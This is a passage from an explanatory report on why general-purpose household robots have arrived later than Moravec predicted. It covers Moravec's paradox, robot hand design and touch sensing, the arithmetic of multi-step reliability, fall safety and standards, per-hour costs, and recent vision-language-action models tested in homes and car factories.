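| Mouse | 2010–2020 | 100,000 | Adapt to their surroundings and learn from reward and punishment | Missed for general-purpose robots, though laboratory robots learn this way |
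| Monkey | 2020–2030 | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in simulation and learn by imitation | Not yet due, though researchers use both methods |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 100 million | Reason, generalise and outperform people at everything | Not yet due |

The 1999 article kept the forecast dates of 2010 for the first generation of robots and 2040 for the last. The first generation was to be as big as people and able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. In 2010 the Berkeley robot was still folding towels very slowly, and the predicted robots are now 16 years overdue. In *Robots*, Moravec (2000) moved the date for the universal robot to 2020, which has also passed.

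Moravec's forecast for a single-task machine was more accurate. In the same timetable, he predicted that by 2010 a small vacuum cleaner would map a home, plan its own routes, recharge itself and empty its dust into a larger container. Roombas gained mapping in 2015 and a self-emptying dock in 2018, so he described the machine correctly but expected it about eight years too early.

Computers became fast enough on schedule. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), an updated version of the 1999 article, reported that desktop computers ran at more than 10,000 MIPS, twice what Moravec had thought a lizard-level robot needed. The update raised the requirement to 20,000 MIPS and kept the 2010 date, but a few expensive desktops already ran at 50,000 MIPS.

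Hardware powerful enough for the human level seems to have arrived too. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, and compares it with a single H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and a graphics card for home computers that Nvidia began selling in 2022 for about $1,600 comes close to it. The comparison is rough, because graphics chips reach such speeds only by doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, but Moravec's forecast of hardware more than 20 years ahead was very good.

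Moravec said in 1999 that if computing power was the main obstacle, robots should match animals and then people as it grew. He said it would count against his view if researchers one day found "specific animal or human skills that elude implementation in robots" even with enough computing power for a whole brain. He thought this might point to some fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack.

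Housework looks like such a skill at the end of 2026, but there are less drastic explanations. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed may be too low. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes that Kurzweil's 1999 estimate was 10¹⁶ operations a second, 100 times Moravec's figure. Learning also takes far more computing than a second of thought. Erdil multiplies the brain's speed by the roughly one billion seconds in a person's first 30 years and gets 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, so a computer that only matched the brain's speed would need 30 years of training. Moravec foresaw part of the solution, which was to train programs on large computers and copy them into many robots. But training also needs suitable examples, which are scarce for robots. Moravec also believed that existing robot arms were good enough for manual work and that only the brain was missing, but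 this is doubtful for robot hands.

The failure of the lizard generation is harder to excuse, because desktop computers have had the specified power for about 18 years. Speed may have been necessary, but it was not enough, so a forecaster could not predict when the robot would arrive from computer prices alone. A real lizard cannot dust a shelf, so there was little reason to think that matching its brain's power would produce a robot that could.

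### Cats, theorems and coffee mugs

In his 1998 paper, Moravec also predicted the order in which computers would match human abilities. He compared these abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared advancing computers to a flood that covers the low ground first. He thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century.

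As Moravec expected, computers mastered arithmetic and chess early and have still not fully mastered hand-eye coordination, but the skills in between came in a different order. By 1992 a program called Sphinx II could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words, after learning from hundreds of hours of recordings. Image recognition improved suddenly around 2012. Walking and running followed, and Envisioning's *Moravec's Paradox* credits reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, with much of the progress in control. Chatbots then learned to hold a conversation, which is at least a large part of social interaction. Theorem proving was supposed to come before these skills. A program did settle a 60-year-old conjecture in algebra in 1996, but AI systems did not solve the Navier–Stokes problem or help to prove the Riemann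 hypothesis until 2026.

Moravec once told IT World Canada that vacuuming a rug was much harder for a computer than proving theorems, but that depends on the theorems and the kind of vacuuming. Programs could prove simple theorems in the 1950s, and in 2002 the Roomba could vacuum a rug tolerably by bumping around at random. Research mathematics is much harder, and so is cleaning a room as a person would, moving the chairs and picking up the socks. Comparing the easy form of one task with the hard form of the other can make either task seem harder.

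The breakthrough in image recognition supports Moravec's emphasis on computing power, because it relied on ideas that dated largely from the 1980s and became practical only with graphics chips. It also contradicted his earlier view of neural networks, the method behind it. In 1991 he had listed them among the fads that produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

AI models still make a surprising number of visual errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and four related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73%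 of wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

This is what Moravec would have expected, but the questions were not a random sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared examples of AI blunders and kept only questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong and where a failure would look absurd. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, found larger gaps. Three people had to answer each of their 2,876 questions correctly before it was included, but the best of eight models got only 65.6% right even with three tries at each, and none got more than 27.5% on counting. Su and colleagues had removed questions that the models had mastered, so these scores understate how well the models see.

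The models beat people on some visual judgments. In *FlowBench* (2026), which tests judgments of distance and position, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions such as which object is closer, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, the model scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. The people and models answered different subsets of the questions, so these gaps are approximate. Still, how long ago vision evolved does not easily explain why a model would be better than people at judging distance but worse at counting mugs.

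### Evolutionary age or training data?

Training data offers a rival explanation. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so perhaps the easy tasks are simply the ones with plenty of examples, or with a cheap way to practise. Chess programs can play millions of games against themselves, and the internet is full of text and computer code. Both explanations predict that chess should be easier than housework. They disagree about old skills with plentiful data and recent skills with little, so those cases are the most useful:

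| | Plenty of examples or practice | Few examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Old skill** | Recognising objects in photographs, walking: machines now do both | Handling varied household objects: still unreliable |
| **Recent skill** | Chess, programming: machines do both very well | Reading undeciphered scripts: little progress |

In these cases, the supply of data predicts the outcome better than how long ago the skill evolved. Walking counts as a task with plenty of data because a simulated robot can practise it millions of times without breaking anything. But there are few examples, and once a machine has learned a task, it is easy to decide that the task had plenty of data. Counting objects in photographs is hard to explain by a lack of data, since there are billions of photographs. It could be that too few of them come with a correct count, but the explanation only helps forecasters who can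 measure the useful data in advance.

Erdil combines the two explanations. He expects machines to take over a task sooner if evolution has done little to optimise it, and if AI can train on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. He argues that evolution cannot have stored a finished skill such as vision in the genes, because the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the genome only about 3 billion letters. It could only have improved the brain's design and its method of learning. A well-designed learner needs fewer examples, so an AI system with a worse design needs more data to compensate. Erdil also corrects Moravec by pointing out that although basic communication is an old skill, computers exchange information much faster than people do, probably because natural selection put little pressure on it.

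The two causes may also be connected, because people perform old skills unconsciously and so leave few records of how they do them. For example, people rarely write down how hard to grip a wet bowl, whereas mathematicians routinely write out their proofs.

In December 2024 Erdil used this reasoning to predict that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, and arts such as writing and composing before it took over the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Two years later that order is holding up, most clearly in mathematics and programming. The prediction was not very risky, since AI could already write a good deal of code in 2024.

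### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers have instead relied on the tasks that interest them. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

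Ignoring tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, can make the paradox appear even when human difficulty doesn't predict machine difficulty. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 that are easy for both, 100 that are hard for both, 100 that are easy only for people and 100 that are easy only for machines. Half of the tasks that people find easy are hard for machines, and so are half of the tasks that people find hard. If researchers ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and every one that is hard for people is easy for machines.

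In 1983, before Moravec's book, Allen Newell described as a "myth" the belief that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that abilities shared with animals, such as recognition, were very difficult. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a forum post, takes the milder position that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for computers, but that the two are not opposites. Erdil thinks the two are related because brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles. In his view, natural selection has hidden the connection by improving some skills much more than others.

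Narayanan's objection is strong against Pinker's slogan, which covers all problems, but weaker against the narrower claim that people underestimate the skills they use without thinking. That claim requires only enough examples to show that the mistake is common, and the robot forecasts since 1950 provide many. Narayanan also overstates the case by denying that the paradox has any predictive power. The researchers surveyed in 2016 would have made better forecasts about laundry and Python if they had taken it seriously.

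He also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning programs of the 1970s worked only in small, closed worlds with complete rules, such as stacking blocks, and broke down elsewhere because they lacked common sense. If people reason with the help of everything they know about the physical world, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that would be easy for a computer. A reader of AI as Normal Technology suggested, more simply, that the early successes came because people had invented formal systems to remove the mess of the real world and then built computers to run them. This would explain arithmetic and chess without appealing to evolution. It also fits the factory record, since a welding line is a physical place from which engineers have removed most of the mess.

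Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that AI could not yet replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as scientific research. The proofs later that year make this look too pessimistic for mathematics. But he also suggested that AI improves fastest where it can get immediate and accurate feedback, and the proofs fit that suggestion, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A robot gets such feedback in a simulator, but in a kitchen a person may have to notice that a plate is still greasy.

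He warns that the paradox can give false comfort about robots. A forecaster who relied on it in 2011 would have expected image recognition to stay hard for a long time, and would have been wrong within about two years. Robots' ability to handle objects could improve just as suddenly. But a robot has to pick up a cup without dropping it, which is more than an image recognition program has to do.

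## Why are hands, reliability and cost hard even with a capable controller?

A robot that always knew what to do next would still have to grip a wet glass without crushing or dropping it, do so thousands of times, stay upright near small children, and cost less than the help it replaces. Better software can make all of this easier, but it cannot stop a cable from fraying or reduce the weight of a robot that falls on someone.

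### Joints and touch

Robot hands now have nearly as many joints as human ones. The human hand has about 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?*, 2025), and the leading robot hands are converging on 20 to 22 (Pei, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, 2026). More joints would probably not help much. The electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found diminishing returns beyond 23 degrees of freedom, though it was designing its own hand at the time.

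Strength is harder to compare. A strong young man can grip with 662 newtons of force, about the weight of 67 kilograms. More than 30 muscles move the human hand, and the largest are in the forearm. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, found that their makers use "fingertip force" for six different measurements. Nobody outside the companies and laboratories that made the hands had checked any of the force, weight or price figures it lists.

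The clearest gap is in touch. Brooks reports in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Together, the four types of receptor respond to steady pressure, skin stretch, and slow and fast vibrations. The MIDAS research hand, which has more touch sensing than many, has 283 sensing points, or one for every 60 human receptors. The ratio is only a rough guide because each MIDAS point measures force in three directions.

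Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long, although she could still see the matches and feel forces in the rest of her hand. She fumbled repeatedly and failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table.

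One of Brooks's readers objected that a person born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that this person's dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. The woman with the matches had no time to adapt, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much weak touch would hamper a robot. But a robot that took four times as long to handle every small object would be a poor substitute for a person, and each task would cost correspondingly more.

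### How hard to squeeze a bowl

Friction holds an object between two fingertips. At each fingertip, it can be at most μ times the finger's pressing force, where μ depends on both surfaces. A 500-gram bowl weighs 4.9 newtons, so two fingers gripping its rim from either side must each press with at least 4.9/(2μ) newtons. That minimum is 4.9 newtons if the bowl is dry and μ is 0.5, and five times as much, 24.5 newtons, if it is soapy and μ is 0.1.

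A camera cannot measure the coefficient of friction, μ. People don't need to know it in advance, because they feel faint vibrations when an object begins to slip, and they tighten their grip. A robot that cannot feel slip has to guess how hard to grip. It may crack a thin glass if it grips too hard, and it will drop the bowl if it grips too lightly. A good controller can reduce the problem by experimenting. Gao and colleagues point out that a small push can show how an object responds to force. But each test takes time, and the hand still needs sensors good enough to detect the response.

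Some commercial hands now have such sensors. The hands of NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, have touch sensing and force control, and they are water-resistant, which matters for washing up. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

### Motors, gears and cables

Small electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force, so most robot fingers need gears. A 100-to-1 gearbox multiplies the motor's turning force by up to 100 and divides its speed by 100. It also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the finger, by the square of that ratio, or 10,000, so a highly geared finger that bumps into a glass tends to keep pushing until the controller reacts, whereas a human finger gives way. Lower gearing makes the finger gentler but requires a larger motor for the same strength.

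Designers also have to decide where to put the motors. Pei compares the main options:

- *Motors at the joints.* The controller can move each joint separately and knows its position accurately. But 16 to 20 small motors are expensive, they get hot, and each finger has limited force.
- *Rigid linkages.* Small rods connect the joints to fewer motors. These hands are strong, durable and cheap, and one costs about $930. Several joints usually have to move together, which makes it harder to turn an object within the hand.
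- *Tendons.* Motors in the forearm pull cables that bend the fingers, much as human muscles do. The fingers can be light and flexible, but the cables rub, stretch and go slack, so the motor's position becomes a poor guide to the fingertip's.

Motors moved out of the fingers still add weight, which the arm has to lift along with whatever the hand is holding. A hand with all its motors in the palm can weigh a quarter as much as a tendon hand with its forearm, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. A stronger hand is usually heavier and needs stronger motors at the elbow and shoulder, which in turn need a bigger battery.

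Unlike human tendons and skin, the cables in a robot hand don't repair themselves as they wear. *PHD-Hand* (2026), which describes a linkage-driven alternative, calls broken cables the most common failure in tendon-driven hands, but other parts may fail first. An open-source tendon hand called ORCA ran for 10,000 cycles without a mechanical failure, but the silicone skin on two fingertips deteriorated after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires snapped on three after about 4,500 to 7,000. A household robot that made 500 grasps a day would reach those numbers in four days to two weeks, and would then keep working with a declining sense of touch.

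The best counter-example is a cheap, 3D-printed tendon hand described in *Aero Hand Open* (2026). Its seven motors cost $209, about two thirds of the total for parts. Its designers opened and closed it more than 400,000 times without breaking a cable or losing any range of movement, equivalent to more than two years of use at 500 grasps a day. However, repeatedly closing a hand strains it less than lifting pans does, and the test covered the cables but not a touch-sensitive skin.

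Another reason for caution is that factories would pay well for durable fingers, yet according to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial use. The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s and has two fingers that slide together and apart.

### Twenty steps in a row

Emptying a dishwasher or making a bed takes many steps, and usually all of them have to succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a 20-step chore succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. The table shows the result for a robot that does ten such chores a day.

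| Success rate per step | Success rate per chore | Failed chores in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 55 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 6 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.6 |

To fail only once a year, the robot could make one mistake in 73,000 steps.

These figures are calculated as if every mistake were final, which is too pessimistic. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up again. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%. Recovery is largely a matter of software, so AI progress could improve reliability a great deal without better hands. But it works only for mistakes the robot can detect and reverse, which excludes a broken glass or a snapped tendon.

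The remaining failures are also harder to handle in a home than in a factory. General Motors and Tesla could give failed tasks back to their workers, but in a home the only person available may be the customer, who bought the robot to avoid the work. An elderly customer may be unable to do the task.

Many robots can also fail at once for the same reason. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. So many cars requested confirmation from remote staff at once that replies were delayed and stopped cars blocked junctions, as Brooks recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). A household robot company with only enough remote staff for an average day would have the same problem if a software update left all its robots needing help on the same morning.

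A demonstration video gives almost no information about any of this. A robot that succeeds at 90% of its steps will complete a 20-step chore about 12% of the time, or once in eight attempts, so a company could film a flawless performance in an afternoon. An honest, unedited video of one success could show a robot from any row of the table. To be 95% confident that a robot fails at fewer than 2% of its chores, a tester would need about 150 successes in a row, under conditions like those in a customer's home.

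Videos also tend to leave out the disorder of real homes. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI, says a maker should show how it learns from failures in real homes (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). His company would benefit if robot makers agreed, but the statistical point doesn't depend on his opinion.

### Why cutting the power is dangerous

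If an industrial arm malfunctions, an emergency stop can cut the power and lock the joints with brakes, so the arm stays where it is. A humanoid on two legs stays upright only by making constant small corrections. Locking its joints may make it topple, and cutting its power lets it collapse.

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a humanoid robot that moves goods in factories and warehouses. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an early version with an external safety controller, which was supposed to make the robot safer. When communication with the robot failed, it fell. The company then moved the safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a halt without falling. It does not help if the motors have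 failed or the battery is dead.

A falling robot can also hurt someone with its legs. Brooks explains that today's humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors, which put a lot of energy into the legs whenever the robot begins to tip. Normally the legs push against the ground and lose that energy within a fraction of a second, but in a fall they may swing freely and hit whatever is in the way.

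The danger increases quickly with size. Brooks's rule is that multiplying every length by *s* multiplies the mass, and the energy needed for the same movement, by *s*³. A robot twice as big therefore needs eight times as much energy. For this reason, Brooks thinks it is a mistake to judge full-size humanoids by the half-size ones that people stand next to at trade shows. He advises staying at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

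His rule is exact for limbs moving at the same speed, but it underestimates the energy of a robot toppling over, because a taller robot's weight also falls further. The energy of the fall grows as *s*⁴, so doubling the size multiplies it by 16. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average humanoid's height as 163 centimetres and its weight as 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 80 centimetres above the floor, a fall can release about 520 joules, roughly as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from five metres. A half-size copy would release about 32 joules. Most of the larger robot's energy might go into the floor, but a toddler underneath could still be badly hurt.

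Agility says it kept every robot it sent to customers behind barriers before Digit 5, which appeared in September 2026 and is designed to work near people without barriers. Digit 5 senses when someone is close and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier than similar machines on wheels. Brooks predicts that, without new types of mechanical systems, walking humanoids will remain too dangerous for close contact beyond 2036. Even complete success in factories would not prove him wrong, because Digit 5 is supposed to keep a safe distance from people, and a robot that helps someone out of bed cannot do that.

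### Safety standards in 2026

No international safety standard for balancing robots is in force yet. Prather and Keller, writing for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, found that most standards assume a robot with a fixed or stable base. The standard for personal care robots says only that designers should minimise the risk of overturning, and refers them to wheelchair tests. Standards for industrial robots limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously per hour. That limit works for a brake or a switch, but a humanoid can fall while all its parts are working, for example if it steps on a toy.

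ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill part of the gap. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026, and it covers only workplaces closed to the public, which excludes household robots. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the finished standard should appear around mid-2028.

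ISO has published an international performance standard for legged robots. Wu (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, reports that it sets out common ways to measure how well these robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. The measurements will be useful to buyers, but they don't cover what happens to a child below when a robot falls on the stairs.

China is moving quickly to set standards for humanoid robots. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December it announced a week of public comment on plans for nine compulsory national standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety, according to Legal Daily's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). These are still plans, so the standards themselves will take longer.

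Without a standard, insurers, employers and parents have little to rely on except the manufacturer's claims. Companies can still sell robots, though, and it would be unfair to blame regulators for the slow arrival of household robots.

### $27 for an hour's work

A $20,000 robot that works two hours a day for three years runs for 2,190 hours, so each hour costs about $9. If it works at a third of human speed, it takes three hours to do what a person does in one, which costs about $27. The table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out electricity, remote operators and repairs, except for the new hands in the last row.

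| Assumption | Cost per hour of running | Cost per hour of human-equivalent work |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $9 | $27 |
| The robot works at human speed | $9 | $9 |
| It runs six hours a day | $3 | $9 |
| It costs $5,000 | $2 | $7 |
| It wears out after one year | $27 | $82 |
| It needs two new $6,500 hands | $15 | $45 |

An American house cleaner typically charges $25 to $50 an hour, so the robot in the original example is competitive only if it rarely breaks and does the work as well as a person. Waymo's gig workers get about $20 for a simple visit to a stuck car. At that price, visits for a household robot that failed six times a month would cost $120, adding about $6 to each hour of human-equivalent work. With 55 failures a month, the visits would cost about $1,100, twice as much as the robot itself.

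The result in this example depends most on how long the robot works each day. Speed matters less if the robot can work while everyone is out or asleep, because three slow hours may cost the owner nothing extra. This is a good argument for a slow robot if it is safe to leave alone and the extra hours do not wear it out sooner. Factories have an advantage because they have work all day. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine minutes, so it could in principle work for most of three shifts.

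Even in industry, the return on a humanoid is unclear. Prather and Keller explain that a buyer can easily value a robot that paints cars for eight hours, because its output can be measured. A general-purpose robot might do a dozen jobs of different value, some hardly worth automating. In 2025, Agility had about $1.8 million in revenue and an operating loss of $140 million. Much of the loss presumably came from developing the technology, so it does not show what a mature robot would cost to run.

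The robot must also compete with appliances. A $500 robot vacuum that runs for an hour a day over three years costs about 46 cents an hour. An $800 dishwasher that washes a load every day for ten years costs 22 cents a load, before water and power. A household that owns both will not pay $27 an hour for a robot to clean floors and wash dishes. It would buy the general-purpose robot for the chores that appliances don't do, and those require the best hands.

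### Cheaper parts, simpler hands and wheels

Prices of robot hands are falling fast. The Shadow hand, long a favourite of researchers, costs more than $100,000, while a newer hand with 22 independently driven joints costs about $6,500. Pei cites Chinese market trackers that expect shipments to rise from about 19,000 hands in 2025 to 70,000 in 2026, which should reduce prices further.

Brooks doubts that the price of whole robots can fall the way computer prices did. Chipmakers made computers cheaper by shrinking their parts, but a robot that lifts objects cannot shrink that way. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his estimate that today's machines may be four times as large as they need to be, which might eventually allow a fourfold cut in price. Even this pessimistic estimate would reduce the $27 to $7. Brooks may also be underestimating the savings from mass production, which do not require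 smaller parts. The hands are already about 15 times cheaper, although the old and new models are not equivalent.

Robots may not need human-like hands for much of their work. The first winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest for warehouse robots, used suction. A hook powered by the wearer's body won a race for people with artificial arms. Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers and found that simpler mechanisms were good enough for moving an object within the hand. They recommend focusing on robustness and softness instead of copying the number of fingers. This would also help with wear. *CRAFT* (2026) reports that a partly soft hand costing less than $600 survives impacts that would break a rigid one.

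But the same review found that hands with more complex mechanisms could do a wider range of tasks, so a cheap gripper probably can't do some of the chores expected of a general-purpose robot. Swappable hands are one compromise. Digit 5 can use a paddle, a pincer, a claw or a five-fingered hand, though changing them takes time and the spares add to the cost.

Wheels solve most of the falling problem, provided the base is wide and heavy enough to stay upright without power. A robot that balances on two wheels can still fall over. Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, expects most future "humanoids" to have wheels, and many to have simple grippers. Wheels handle stairs badly, so a wheeled robot would suit a flat or a hospital much better than a house with bedrooms upstairs.

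AI may also improve the hardware. Pei describes a neural network that predicts the forces in a robot's tendons to within 3% of the motors' maximum force. This helped a controller follow fingertip paths 50% more accurately on real fingers, so software can compensate for some of the friction and slack that make cables troublesome. AI could also propose thousands of designs and test them in simulation before anyone builds one.

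Engineers would still have to test the best designs, because simulations cannot yet predict exactly when a cable will fray or a fingertip will split. Testing need not take long. Aero Hand Open's 400,000 cycles took just over 90 hours, and a laboratory can test many hands at once. If AI makes design much faster, durable hands could arrive sooner than the past 60 years suggest. Proving that a full-size robot is safe around children will probably take longer, because it requires experience in many homes, which companies cannot responsibly collect until they have good evidence that the robot is safe.

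## How far has machine learning changed what robots can do?

Since 2025, robots have tidied bedrooms, folded laundry and made coffee in places not rebuilt for them, and a single trained program can now attempt hundreds of tasks. These robots are slow, and even the best fail most of the harder household jobs set by outside testers. Engineers now build robot controllers that learn from examples, and this approach accounts for both the progress and many of the remaining failures.

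People programmed each stage of the Berkeley robot's towel-folding by hand, and very little of that work would have helped it load a dishwasher. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of deployed industrial robots still follow scripts or a remote operator's commands. A vision-language-action model replaces the separate scripts with one neural network, and engineers teach it a new task mainly by adding examples. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with RT-2, and Physical Intelligence followed with π0 in 2024.

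### From photographs to movements

A vision-language-action model usually develops and works as follows:

1. *Web images and text.* The network learns to connect pictures with words. It finds out what a dishwasher looks like and that plates go in it, but nothing about moving an arm.
2. *Demonstrations.* People steer a robot through a task by teleoperation, often hundreds of times. The robot records its camera images, the instruction, its joint positions and the operator's commands, and the network learns to predict the commands from the rest.
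3. *Short sequences of movement.* On the job, the network outputs about a second of movement at a time.
4. *Practice.* The robot attempts the task itself, and engineers train the network further on its successes, its failures and people's corrections.

The third step needs some mathematics, because a language model chooses its next word from a fixed list, while a joint can move by any amount. RT-2 divided each range of movement into 256 intervals and treated the intervals as words. π0 gradually turns random numbers into a movement. Let *A* be a sequence of movements from a demonstration and *ε* a random sequence of the same length. In training, the computer mixes them as *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, with *τ* between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the random sequence to the demonstrated one. To act, the robot starts from a random sequence and follows the predicted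 direction in ten small steps.

This method can handle tasks that people do in more than one way. If half the operators moved a cup to the left of a vase and half to the right, a network trained to output the average movement would drive the cup into the vase. A network that starts from noise will usually move it to one side or the other.

Robots that learn only by copying people can be poor at recovering from mistakes, which practice can fix. Skilled operators rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations contain few examples of getting out of it. A small error can take the robot into a position that no operator was ever in, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. To train a model called π\*0.6, released in November 2025, Physical Intelligence had people take over when the robot was going wrong, and also let it practise alone. A second network estimated how much longer the robot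 needed to finish. Movements that brought it closer to finishing than expected were labelled "good", and when the robot was put to work, the model was always instructed to produce good movements. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of jobs finished per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Learned skills also transfer between robots more easily than scripted ones. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

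### Unfamiliar homes

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on wheeled, two-armed robots in homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, put clothes in a basket and straightened bedcovers during jobs that could last 10 to 15 minutes. For the training data, the company had recorded about 400 hours of similar robots working in about 100 homes. Nearly all the other training examples came from different robots, laboratory tasks and the web. The model performed better as the number of homes in the training data grew, and with about 100 homes its performance approached that of a model trained in the test homes.

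This was new, because every earlier household robot either did one chore or depended on a home, an operator or a program prepared for it. But the main scores included credit for each completed step, so a robot that put away three dishes out of four scored well without finishing the task. Physical Intelligence's 2026 model, π0.7, passed more demanding tests in six unfamiliar rooms, again under its makers' supervision.

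The company's longest runs are better evidence of how well its robots work without help. With π\*0.6, one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Two hours of folding laundry is much more than a demonstration with one towel, but it is short compared with the life of a household appliance. Nobody outside the company chose the clothes or the home.

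### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind has published success rates for a wider range of tasks. Its July 2026 model, Gemini Robotics 2, could control a whole humanoid, which walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the robot's success rates with a five-fingered hand: 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% for screwing one in and 44% for tying a rubbish bag. Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster.

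Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, appeared on 10 November 2026. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 200 tasks and found that, depending on the type of task, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than a baseline model's, and that it worked 20% to 30% faster. The Chinese technology site 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives examples:

| Task | Baseline success rate | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
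|---|---|---|
| Pack pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The zeros make progress look slightly faster than it was. The July model had already managed 32% on a dustpan task, so the baseline was presumably an older model or a different set-up. The right-hand column is more informative. It includes tasks with cloth, ribbon and tools, which most earlier robots could not handle, but it also shows that the robot failed to fold trousers more often than it succeeded.

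Gemini Robotics 2.5 also controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line would need them. A second AI model tracked the sequence while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

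凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the pace of the line. The number of trials matters because a small sample makes the result less certain. If the robot succeeded 24 times in 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, whereas with 960 successes in 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. Pace matters too, since a robot that picked one bracket a minute and failed on 4% of them would need attention about every 25 minutes.

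Picking loose parts from a bin is a step beyond working at fixed positions on a welding line, but factories already had camera-guided arms that could do it for particular parts. The Mercedes-Benz robot was new because it used a general model, which can also pack pastries.

### Language models at the controls

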